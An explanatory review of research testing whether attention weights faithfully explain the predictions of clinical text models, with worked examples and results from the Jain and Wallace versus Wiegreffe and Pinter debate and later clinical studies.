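# Do attention weights explain the predictions of clinical text models? Testing them against sentences that experts marked as relevant

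## What are attention weights, and what would make them an explanation?

Attention weights are numbers that many neural networks compute for the words or sentences of a text. Each weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights over a text sum to 1. They set how much each word or sentence counts in the weighted average that the network uses to make its prediction. The technique comes from machine translation. The network in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) computes a new weighted sum over the source sentence for each word it produces, so it doesn't have to compress the whole sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers). Models with attention now screen interview transcripts for depression, assign diagnosis codes to hospital records and estimate survival from clinicians' notes.

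A model produces attention weights as part of making a prediction, one number for each piece of text, and they are easy to display. Developers of clinical models colour the sentences by weight and show the coloured text to clinicians as the reason for the prediction. Since 2019 researchers have argued over whether the weights do explain the prediction.

Paolo, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer*, use attention weights to explain a model's predictions. They trained the model on the free-text reports of 231 patients with advanced disease at an Italian centre. For one patient, it predicted an 86 per cent risk of death within 29 months. Sentences that mention aortic insufficiency, a heart attack and the drugs Tiklid and Folingrav received weights of 0.081 and 0.069, which were high for that patient's reports, so Paolo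 and colleagues attribute the risk score mainly to those conditions and treatments. They write that the highlights mark what the model "deemed most crucial during the decision-making process". But the two weights add up to only 0.15, so about 85 per cent of the weight lay elsewhere in the reports.

Others read the weights similarly. In *Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement*, Wei, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 language model to Tanzanian medical records and found high attention on keywords such as "age" and "missed appointments". They took this to suggest that these factors are "most critical" for the prediction. *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* plots the thirty phrases that received the most attention when a language model graded one patient's anaesthetic risk, including "cirrhosis" and "diabetes",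 to show what the model emphasised. In research on depression, Vyalla, Prasad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* that most explainable methods rely either on attention weights or on linguistic features chosen in advance. The review *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, however, notes that the reliability of attention weights as explanations is under debate.

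### Attention pooling, step by step

Attention pooling produces these weights and then uses them. The model's encoder first turns a text into vectors h₁, h₂, … hₙ, one for each word or sentence. A scoring function then gives each vector a score eᵢ. In the simplest version, the model has learned one further vector u, and the score is the dot product u·hᵢ, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) considers two common scoring functions, a rescaled dot product and a small neural layer.

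The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into weights:

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

Scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model uses the weights to average the vectors,

v = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

and computes its output from v. If the output layer is linear, the output is θ·v plus a constant, where θ is another learned vector. For a yes-or-no diagnosis a final function squeezes this number into a probability between 0 and 1.

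The softmax makes every attention weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1, whatever the text contains. An interview without one clinically relevant sentence therefore still has a most attended sentence, and a display that scales its colours to the highest weight will highlight that sentence as brightly as the most attended sentence in any other interview.

Models for long documents usually pool twice. *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) uses word weights to combine the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, then sentence weights to combine the sentence vectors into a document vector. A word's share in the document is roughly the product of the two weights. For example, a word with half the weight in a sentence that has a weight of 0.04 ends up with 0.02. In their figures, Yang and colleagues took the square root of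 the sentence weight before multiplying, to keep important words visible in unimportant sentences. This would raise the same word to 0.10. The choice is sensible for legibility, but the figures no longer show the numbers the model used. Paolo and colleagues' lung cancer model also pools twice, first the words that an earlier step has recognised as medical terms, then the sentences.

Medical coding assigns standard diagnosis and procedure codes (ICD codes) to a patient's record. One hospital stay can receive many codes, and the evidence for each may be in a different part of the record. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach et al., 2018) therefore gives each code its own attention weights. All codes share the encoder, but each has its own vector u, which produces a separate set of weights over the discharge summary, and its own output vector (β in the paper).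 The paper's largest experiment covers 8,922 codes, and the average summary in its training data has about 1,500 words and 16 codes. The model computes 8,922 sets of weights for each summary, nearly all of them for codes that the patient does not have.

### A large weight on a small effect

When the output layer is linear, as it is in Mullenbach and colleagues' model before the output is converted to a probability, the output θ·v is the sum of a contribution aᵢ(θ·hᵢ) from each sentence. This contribution is the sentence's weight aᵢ times its output score θ·hᵢ, which is what the model would return if all the weight went to that sentence.

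Suppose a model estimates the severity of depression from an interview of three sentences, and leave the constant out.

| Sentence | Weight | Output score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I moved here about three years ago." | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "I can't remember when I last slept through." | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| "I still see my sister every Sunday." | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The output is 0.56. A display of the weights would put the strongest colour on the sentence about moving house, which contributes 0.06 of it. The sentence about sleep has half the weight but contributes ten times as much, so with the weights held fixed, the most attended sentence is not the most influential one. The sentence about the sister lowers the output by more than the sentence about moving house raises it, but the display would give it only a faint tint of the same colour.

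The formulas allow a trained model to end up like this. In Mullenbach and colleagues' model, the vector u determines where the weight goes, and a separate parameter, the vector β, determines how the weighted text affects the output. Training adjusts both to make predictions accurate, so one would expect some agreement between them, since putting large weights on vectors that don't affect the output does little to improve accuracy. How much they agree has to be measured in each model.

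Part of the discrepancy comes from the length of the vectors. An appendix to *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) shows that a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2.0 to the sum, twice the length contributed by a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. For this reason, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. This measure accounts for vector length but doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative, because a length, like a weight, is never negative.

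Softmax makes every attention weight positive, so the weight can't show whether an input supports a prediction or counts against it. This matters outside toy examples too. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed or masked the input that an explanation method ranked highest, then measured the change in the model's confidence in its prediction. If the method gives that input a positive weight, confidence should fall. Where confidence rose, the input had counted against the prediction. Across nine datasets of text and images, raw attention weights were among the worst of the nine methods tested. Methods that multiply the weight by a gradient, which can be positive or negative, did much better. None of the datasets is clinical, so the size of the problem in patient records remains unknown, but clinical models that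 use softmax attention have the same limitation.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, reach a similar conclusion. They derive exactly what several explanation methods return for a network with a single attention layer and a linear output, and conclude that methods applied after training capture more than the attention weights do. Their opening example is a classifier that labels text as positive or negative. Attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods they applied did. All the methods marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only two could show that a word counted against the prediction.

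Paolo and colleagues feed the averaged vector into a further neural network with several layers, where the effect of one sentence depends on what the others have put into the average. In that model, the 86 per cent risk can't be split into separate contributions from each sentence, so a sentence's weight is less direct evidence of the reason for the prediction than it is in the table.

### Weight on a position, and weight on its text

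In most models, hᵢ represents more than sentence i, because the encoder mixes in information from the surrounding text before attention is applied. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, illustrate this with a film review. The vector at the word "movie" may be only 80 per cent "movie", with the other 20 per cent from "the" and "good". A high weight on that vector does not mean that the word "movie" mattered, or that it alone did.

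The encoder determines how far the mixing reaches. Mullenbach and colleagues use a convolution, a filter that slides along the text and combines neighbouring words, ten at a time in their main experiment. Each weight therefore applies to a short window, and a coder who reads the words around the peak will see nearly everything that went into it. Yang and colleagues use a recurrent encoder, which processes the sequence in both directions and carries a running state from each step to the next. It does this over words and then over sentences, and they say that each sentence's vector also summarises the neighbouring sentences, while still focusing on the sentence itself. They consider this a strength, and it does help accuracy. In a glowing restaurant review, for example, their model gave little weight to "I don't even like scallops", which looks negative until one reads on.

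*An Order-Sensitive Hierarchical Neural Model for Early Lung Cancer Detection* (Vagliano, Rios and colleagues, 2025) applies the same design to the notes of Dutch general practitioners. Each visit replaces a sentence, and the recurrent encoder runs over a patient's visits in both directions. The vector for a visit in March can therefore include information about a cough recorded in January or weight loss recorded in June. If a heat map of this model highlighted the March visit, a doctor might find nothing relevant in the March note.

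Paolo and colleagues' model seems to have less of this problem at the level of sentences. It encodes the reports sentence by sentence and pools the results directly, without a second encoder on top, so a sentence weight probably does belong to that sentence. Within a sentence, however, the model pools only the recognised medical terms. Paolo and colleagues justify leaving out all other words by pointing out that the terms' vectors already contain the context. This is a fair defence, but it also means that a weight on "infarction" may partly be a weight on neighbouring words, such as "no history of".

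Mixing also undermines the contributions in the table. If an encoder copied the content of the sleep sentence into the vector of the sentence about moving house, that vector could have an output score near 2.0, with both a large weight and a large contribution. Both measures would then make the sentence about moving house look important, even though its words had nothing to do with the estimate.

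### Faithful and plausible explanations

The complaint in all these cases is that the highlighted text doesn't accurately show what the model did, which is a separate issue from whether the text looks sensible to a doctor. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the field its standard terms for this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, because its reader will act on it. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch,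 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, adds that such accounts can hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

The lung cancer study contains a clinical case in which the two come apart. Paolo and colleagues showed four specialists the reports of four patients, coloured by weight, and asked how far they agreed with the colouring. Overall agreement came to 67.2 per cent. The dissent had a pattern: the clinicians wanted more importance for parts of the CT and MRI descriptions and for the diagnosis itself. But almost every patient in the cohort had the same diagnosis, and a fact that hardly varies cannot help a model tell patients with a short survival from patients with a long one. A highlight on the diagnosis would have pleased the clinicians and misdescribed the model. The lower weight looked wrong to them and may well have been right. (That argument does not cover the scans,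 whose descriptions presumably do differ from patient to patient.)

Dementia research supplies an opposite case, in which an explanation looks plausible but is false. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, hid costly tests such as amyloid scans from a prognostic model and filled the gaps by five standard methods. Depending on the method, between 12 and 23 per cent of the explanatory credit went to tests the model had not been given for that patient. Language models then wrote reports from these credits, and some cited the absent tests as evidence. A neurologist would find it normal for a report to base a forecast of Alzheimer's disease on an amyloid scan, but here the model had no scan. Kamalov's credits are Shapley values, a different technique from attention. One could also object that the model did compute with the filled-in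 value, but the report is still false as an account of the evidence about this patient.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Attention is their example of a method that was given this label before anyone had checked. It has often been assumed to be faithful because the weights are part of the model's computation. They also identify two assumptions behind heat maps, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The second is harder to defend when an encoder mixes information across sentences. They do not conclude that heat maps are worthless. Every explanation simplifies, so a search for counterexamples will always find some, and they would rather have researchers establish how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

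That requires a measurement, and Lyu and colleagues report that the field has not settled on one. Agreement with experts, including recall@k, the share of expert-marked sentences among the most attended ones, measures plausibility. Paolo and colleagues ran one check that needs no clinician. They retrained their model on shuffled survival outcomes and compared its attention weights with those of the real model. The average cosine similarity was 0.578, where 1 would mean the same pattern, so the weights depend at least partly on the true outcomes. Even if that dependence were strong, the weights could still fail to track what each sentence contributes.

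### Gradients and leave-one-out

Gradient-based importance measures how fast the model's output changes when a word's vector changes slightly. The faster the output changes, the more important the word. Jain and Wallace compute it with the attention weights frozen, so the score excludes the effect of any shift in attention that the small change would cause.

Leave-one-out is cruder and easier to picture. It measures how far the prediction moves when one word or sentence is deleted and the model is run again. Because the encoder also runs again, the result includes the deleted text's effect on the vectors of its neighbours.

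The three sentences show that neither measure is a neutral test of attention. If the attention weights are held fixed and the output is linear, the gradient for sentence i is aᵢθ. Its size is proportional to the weight, so ranking the sentences by gradient size reproduces the attention ranking, which an analyst might mistake for confirmation. Multiplying the gradient by the sentence's vector gives 0.06, 0.60 and −0.10, the contributions in the table. Jain and Wallace's score for a word includes this multiplication, but they then drop the sign.

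Leave-one-out gives a third answer. When a sentence is removed, the remaining weights rescale to sum to 1. Assuming that the encoder does no mixing, removing the sentence about sleep lowers the output from 0.56 to about −0.06. Removing the sentence about moving house raises it to 1.25, a slightly larger change, because most of the freed weight goes to the sentence about sleep. So the most attended sentence does matter in this sense, but it lowered the estimate, whereas a clinician who saw it highlighted beside a high depression score would infer that it had raised it.

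## Does changing the attention weights change the prediction?

Leave-one-out changes the text, but an analyst can also keep the text fixed, overwrite a trained model's attention weights and rerun only the last step. If very different weights give the same prediction, it is hard to argue that the original weights were the reason for it. Jain and Wallace ran this experiment in 2019, and for most documents the prediction barely changed. The clearest exception was in clinical text, where changing the weights usually did change the output when the model had predicted that a patient had diabetes.

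Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied later the same year. Wiegreffe had a stake in the matter as a co-author of Mullenbach and colleagues' medical-coding model, which Jain and Wallace cite as an example of attention presented as interpretable. (They admit in a footnote that one of them had made the same sort of claim himself.)

Both papers used two tasks built from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. In the diabetes task, a model reads a discharge summary and predicts whether it has the ICD code for diabetes. In the anemia task, every summary comes from a patient with anemia, and the model predicts whether the anemia is acute or chronic. The summaries average about 1,900 words for diabetes and 2,200 for anemia. The main model in both papers is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), a kind of recurrent encoder, followed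 by attention pooling and a simple output layer. Although the two tasks are similar, their results supported opposite sides of the debate.

### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

Before changing any attention weights, Jain and Wallace compared them with gradient-based importance and leave-one-out. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on the share of word pairs in a document that two measures rank in the same order. Tau is 1 if the measures agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none, so a tau of 0.44 means they agree on 72 per cent of pairs.

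| Task and class | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradients, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes: absent | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes: present | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Anemia: acute | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Anemia: chronic | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The averaging encoder in the last column processes each word without information from its neighbours. Each word's attention weight is therefore a factor in its gradient score, which guarantees some agreement between the two. A recurrent encoder mixes in information from the surrounding words, and Jain and Wallace suspect that this weakens the agreement.

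All the correlations in the MIMIC tasks are statistically significant, but this means little because the documents are so long. A summary of 1,858 words has about 1.7 million pairs of words, enough to make even a weak correlation significant.

The same count shows why tau is an awkward measure here. Suppose five words in a summary indicate diabetes. Only about half of one per cent of the pairs include any of them, so nearly all of the score depends on how the two measures order words like "the" and "Tuesday". Attention could rank the five words perfectly and still get a mediocre tau. This may be why the table shows lower agreement for patients with diabetes than for those without, even though attention works best for patients with diabetes in the next experiments.

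Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem but answer that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures agree with each other better than either agrees with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. This is a fair answer about the ranking as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether attention ranks the right few words at the top. Those are the words a clinician looks at, and Jain and Wallace concede that agreement may be strong there.

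### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace kept the encoder's vectors fixed, reassigned the existing weights to random positions a hundred times and recorded the median change in the output. In many documents, one word had a large weight, but shuffling the weights made almost no difference to the output.

Instead of changing the weights at random, the adversarial test uses an optimiser to find, for each document, weights that differ as much as possible from the originals while moving the output by no more than 0.01. The test measures difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. For many documents, the search came close to that maximum. Jain and Wallace open their paper with a negative film review for which the model outputs 0.01 both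 with its original weights, which highlight "waste", and with the adversarial weights, which highlight "was".

The three-sentence interview from the previous section shows how easy the search can be. The weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gave an output of 0.56. The weights 0, 0.52 and 0.48 give the same output, even though the sentence about moving house, which had the most weight before, now has none. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.29. A text of 1,858 words allows many more alternatives, because 1,857 weights can be chosen freely and only one output has to match.

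When the output layer is linear, changing the attention weights can move the prediction only within a limited range. The output before conversion to a probability is a weighted average of the words' output scores plus a constant, so it always lies between the lowest and highest scores, shifted by that constant. If the scores are nearly equal, no choice of weights can move the output far. If one or two words have scores far above the rest, the output depends heavily on how much weight those words get.

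That probably explains the results for diabetes. Among patients whom the model classified as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the adversarial search found only weights fairly close to the originals. Among the other patients, the search easily found very different weights. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are highly reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops when those words lose their weight. If a summary contains no such words, the model can attend to the medication list or the discharge address and predict "no diabetes" either way.

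These tests support the highlights a clinician sees on a positive diabetes prediction, but they give almost no support to the highlights on a negative one. Jain and Wallace call the positive cases an exception to the rule, and they describe no similar exception for anemia.

### Removing the most attended items first

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, written independently at about the same time, Serrano and Smith asked the narrower question of whether the weights correctly rank the attention layer's own inputs, regardless of what the encoder has put into them. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the classifier's last layer again. Their data were product reviews, film reviews and questions from Yahoo Answers, with five or ten possible classes and no clinical text.

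Removing the most attended sentence usually affected the prediction more than removing a random one. In 12.2 per cent of film reviews, the decision changed only when the most attended sentence was removed, and in 1.4 per cent only when the random one was. But in 84.2 per cent neither removal changed the decision, and on the other three datasets this figure was between 87 and 90 per cent. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over several sentences, any of which would be enough. They still found the result surprising, because most of these texts have ten sentences or fewer.

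They then removed items in ranked order until the decision flipped, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. They compared four orders: by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient times the weight. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order. But in ten of the sixteen models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all sixteen, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

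The interview example shows why. With a linear output layer, the gradient of the output with respect to a sentence's attention weight is the sentence's output score, and multiplying it by the weight gives the sentence's contribution. Suppose the model reports depression whenever the output is above zero. An analyst who removes sentences in order of attention weight starts with the one about moving house, which raises the output to 1.25, and has to remove a second sentence to flip the decision. If the analyst goes by contribution instead, the first sentence removed is the one about sleep, and that alone flips the decision.

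The encoder also made a large difference here. In models that applied attention directly to single words, without an encoder, removing far fewer weights changed the decision, and removing them in order of attention worked about as well as removing them in order of gradient, or better. Models with a convolutional encoder came in between, at least where attention ran over all the words of a text. With a recurrent encoder and attention over hundreds of words, the decision often stayed the same until very many weights had been removed. This pattern is consistent with an encoder that has copied the decisive information into many positions.

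In this design, the weights carry noisy information about importance, and better rankings are available with little extra computation. Serrano and Smith describe attention as "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and left them alone. Their objections are to the shuffled and adversarial weights.

One objection is that a model computes attention weights with parameters it learned together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights directly, without using those parameters, and did so separately for each document. They did not show that any trained model would produce such weights, let alone one model for all documents. They acknowledge part of this, noting that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the model's attention parameters.

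The other objection, from Wiegreffe and Pinter, is that attention offers an explanation of a prediction, not the only one, so a second set of weights that fits equally well does not make the first false. A clinician who wants some evidence in the record for a diagnosis can accept two valid highlights, but a developer who wants to know whether the model relied on the diagnosis or on a hospital template cannot, because that question has one answer per model. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this limit, writing that if a model can produce diverse weights for the same prediction, attention analysis does not give an understanding of how the model's inputs lead to its outputs.

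Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests. The simplest sets all attention weights equal and retrains the model. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model didn't need attention, and its weights are a poor source of explanations. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds. On two news datasets, uniform weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets from the debate. Of the six datasets, the two clinical ones showed the largest losses, from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia. Attention therefore improved accuracy on both clinical tasks, though the model kept most of its accuracy with uniform weights.

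For the seed comparison, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model eight times from different random starting values and measured how much the attention weights differed. This gives a baseline for the adversarial results, because ordinary models can also diverge by chance. For patients without diabetes, the weights were already fairly arbitrary from one run to the next, so Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace's adversarial result is less impressive there. They are right, but the same variation makes the heat map less reliable for those patients, since a retrained copy of the model may highlight something else.

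Their third test answers their own first objection. They trained a complete adversarial model, with one set of parameters for all documents, to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The loss function for each document is

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ·KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where the first term is the difference between the two models' predictions (for a yes-or-no task, the difference in probability), the second is a measure of how far apart their weights are, and λ sets how much the second counts. Such models do exist. On diabetes, one had weights 0.409 away from the original's in Jensen-Shannon divergence and the same F1 of 0.775. On anemia, one reached 0.481 with an F1 of 0.942, a shade better than the original.

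Jain and Wallace's central claim held up under the stricter test, but in a weaker form. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the curves support the view that attention is easy to manipulate, though less easy than the document-by-document search had suggested. Attention was again harder to manipulate for diabetic patients, whose predictions started to drift much sooner as the weights moved away from the originals.

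### Why diabetes and anemia gave different verdicts

The two tasks give different results on the fourth test, the diagnostic model. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the recurrent encoder with a small network that processes each word separately, and forced it to use attention weights taken from elsewhere. This network should predict well if the weights mark words that are informative on their own, and it should do equally well with adversarial weights if they are an equally good account of the task.

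| Model | Diabetes F1 | Anemia F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Recurrent encoder, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Word-by-word model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

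On diabetes, the simple model scored 0.753 with the original weights and only 0.503 with the adversarial ones. The original weights also worked better than the weights the simple model learned in training. On anemia, the adversarial weights worked just as well as the original ones.

Wiegreffe and Pinter treat anemia as an outlier and explain it in a footnote. The dataset has more positive (chronic) cases than negative ones, and positive cases in such records tend to contain a few highly indicative words. They argue that this made the helpful weights hard to replace, so the adversary diverged less from the original (about 0.58) than in the other tasks (above 0.61). This may be part of the reason, but the gap is small, and the table suggests a simpler explanation.

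With uniform weights, which average all the words in the summary, the word-by-word model reaches 0.873 on anemia. The evidence must be spread widely enough for a plain average to pick it up. The original weights add only 0.058, so bad weights can do little harm. On diabetes, the plain average reaches 0.404 and the original weights add 0.349. There, a few decisive words among nearly two thousand have little effect on the average unless they are given more weight.

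F1 depends on the share of positive cases, which widens the contrast between anemia and diabetes. About 64 per cent of the anemia test cases are positive, so a model that always answered "chronic" would score 0.78. Only 20 per cent of the diabetes cases are positive, so a model that always predicted the positive class would score 0.33. An anemia score above 0.90 also leaves less room to see a difference.

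The diabetes result is less secure than the gap between 0.753 and 0.503 suggests. For the diagnostic test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the adversary trained with λ = 0.001. On diabetes, that adversary had an F1 of 0.690, well below the original model's 0.775 (both figures are in their appendix). Its weights may have been a poor guide partly because they came from a poorer model. Another adversary imitated the original better, with an F1 of 0.775, but its weights were closer to the original's, and the paper does not report how well they guided the simple model. The general point holds, because on film reviews the same setting gave an adversary that matched the original's accuracy, and its weights still guided the simple model badly (0.700 against 0.905).

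With uniform weights (first column), neither model can select words through attention, yet the recurrent model scores 0.706 on diabetes and the word-by-word model only 0.404. The recurrent encoder apparently does much of the selecting itself, by carrying the signs of diabetes into the vectors of other words before the attention layer processes them. Displaying the attention weights would not reveal this selection.

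The type of task may matter more than its medical content. The diabetes task is to detect a condition, which a few words can confirm but no particular words rule out. The anemia task is to distinguish between two kinds of patient, and evidence for either may be spread throughout the record. One would therefore expect attention weights to be more informative in detection tasks, and mainly for positive cases.

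### Readmission, mortality and surgical complications

Two coding tasks provide limited evidence, and both require the model to recover something that the discharge summary may state outright. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) turned to outcomes that had not yet been recorded. They used MIMIC-III to predict readmission within 30 days and death within a year, and also for phenotyping, which means identifying which of 25 conditions, such as pneumonia or shock, a patient has. They used the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict complications after hip or knee surgery.

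Jain and colleagues also tried a new kind of substitute weight, based on a logistic regression on word counts. The regression gives each word in the vocabulary a log-odds coefficient, which measures how strongly the word's presence is associated with the outcome. They took the absolute value of each word's coefficient and passed the results through a softmax. These weights have a clear meaning but ignore context, so "pneumonia" gets the same score after "treated for" as after "no sign of". Jain and colleagues either substituted them into a trained model at prediction time or trained a new model with them from the start.

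The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | LSTM without attention | Learned attention | Log-odds weights swapped in | Log-odds weights in training | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
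| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hip complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Phenotyping | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Attention raised the LSTM's AUC by about 0.1 throughout. This is a real gain, but it only brought the LSTM level with logistic regression, a far simpler method whose coefficients are easy to read. The baseline also had no attention, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter would have used uniform weights. Some of the gain may therefore come from pooling the whole text rather than from choosing the right words in it.

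The results for the attention weights were similar to the earlier ones. The correlation between weights and gradients was between 0.24 and 0.49 for the LSTM and between 0.55 and 0.89 for a simple word-by-word encoder. In most cases, Jain and colleagues could find quite different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one intensive-care note, whose most relevant terms included "tracheobronchomalacia" and "respiratory failure", adversarial weights changed the output from 0.694 to 0.699.

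The log-odds weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, but using them lowered AUC only slightly. The surgical results are somewhat uncertain because the test sets contain only 48 patients with knee complications and 75 with hip complications. The drop was larger in the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on finding the rarer positive cases. Swapping the weights into a trained model lowered this area from 0.58 to 0.48 for phenotyping and from 0.47 to 0.41 for mortality. Training with log-odds weights from the start recovered most of the loss for phenotyping (0.56) but hardly any for mortality (0.42).

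I think this last variant is the most awkward one for a defender of attention. When weights are swapped into a finished model, a defender can object that the parts were never trained to work together. That objection doesn't apply to a model trained with log-odds weights, which performs about as well on most of these tasks but produces a different heat map. This doesn't prove that the learned weights misdescribe their own model, but it does mean that good performance is no evidence that a heat map highlights the words that matter for the patient.

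### Retraining the same model a thousand times

In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained an LSTM with attention from a thousand random starting points to predict mortality and sort patients into severity groups. Wiegreffe and Pinter had compared eight training runs. For the same patient, the thousand models did not consistently give high attention weights to the same measurements at the same times. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable for interpreting clinical decisions.

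Their data were numeric time series, not text. A model of this kind attends to a particular variable at a particular hour, and neighbouring readings of the same variable often carry nearly the same information, so weight can presumably move from one reading to the next without making the prediction worse. Words are less interchangeable, although clinical notes contain a lot of repetition. The result is a reason to run the same check on text models, but it can't replace that check. Variation between training runs is also a known problem for text models in medical coding.

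Inconsistency between models also doesn't show by itself that any of them has unfaithful weights. Two models might rely on different measurements, and each model's weights might correctly reflect the ones it uses. But the inconsistency makes the weights a weaker basis for conclusions about the patient. If a clinician reads a highlighted blood-pressure value as a finding about this patient's risk, and the next training run would have highlighted something else, then the highlight depends heavily on the model's random starting values.

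*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result on similar data. It tested six explanation methods on diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV, the successor database. One method, which multiplies attention maps by their gradients, outperformed each of the other five in at least four of the six combinations of model and task where it could be applied. It also ran about fifteen times faster than integrated gradients, its closest rival. Fan and colleagues present this as a success for attention "when leveraged properly", but they did not test the raw weights, and multiplying by a gradient is the same fix that had worked for Serrano and Smith seven years earlier.

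### Attempts to train more faithful attention

If mixing in the encoder is the trouble, one remedy is to put some unmixed information back. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, gave every word in the vocabulary a learned score that is the same wherever the word appears. The model multiplies each vector by its attention weight and by this score before adding up, so the weighted sum becomes

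v = a₁s₁h₁ + a₂s₂h₂ + … + aₙsₙhₙ

where sᵢ is the score of the word at position i. A word that matters for the task in general can now count for more than its context alone would give it. Other groups had tried different remedies in 2020, among them an extra training objective at the level of words and a recurrent encoder modified to put less repeated information into its vectors.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested their method on five datasets, including the anemia task, by deleting words from the text in ranked order until the model's decision changed. On anemia, their simplest variant needed an average of 44 deletions out of about 2,200 words, compared with 220 for the ordinary model. Their method hardly changed accuracy.

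That is a fivefold improvement, but most of the benefit appeared only when Chrysostomou and Aletras multiplied the weights by their gradients. With one common type of attention, the new scores reduced the share of words that had to be deleted to flip a prediction from 32 to 17 per cent under this combined ranking, averaged over all datasets and encoders. When words were ranked by raw weight, the share fell only from 44 to 39 per cent. When only the word with the highest raw weight was deleted, the new scores made a flip slightly less likely. A clinician reading the usual heat map, which shows raw weights, would therefore have gained very little.

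Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, returned to the original tasks, including diabetes and anemia, and found that attention can indicate which of the encoder's vectors carry more information about the output. They estimated how much information the vectors at each attention rank carry, then checked whether higher ranks carry more. For an LSTM with additive attention, the type that Jain and Wallace mainly used, the rank correlation averaged 0.92. For scaled dot-product attention, the average over all encoders was only 0.45. Even in models trained adversarially, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's work, the correlation fell by no more than 0.05 on the two clinical tasks.

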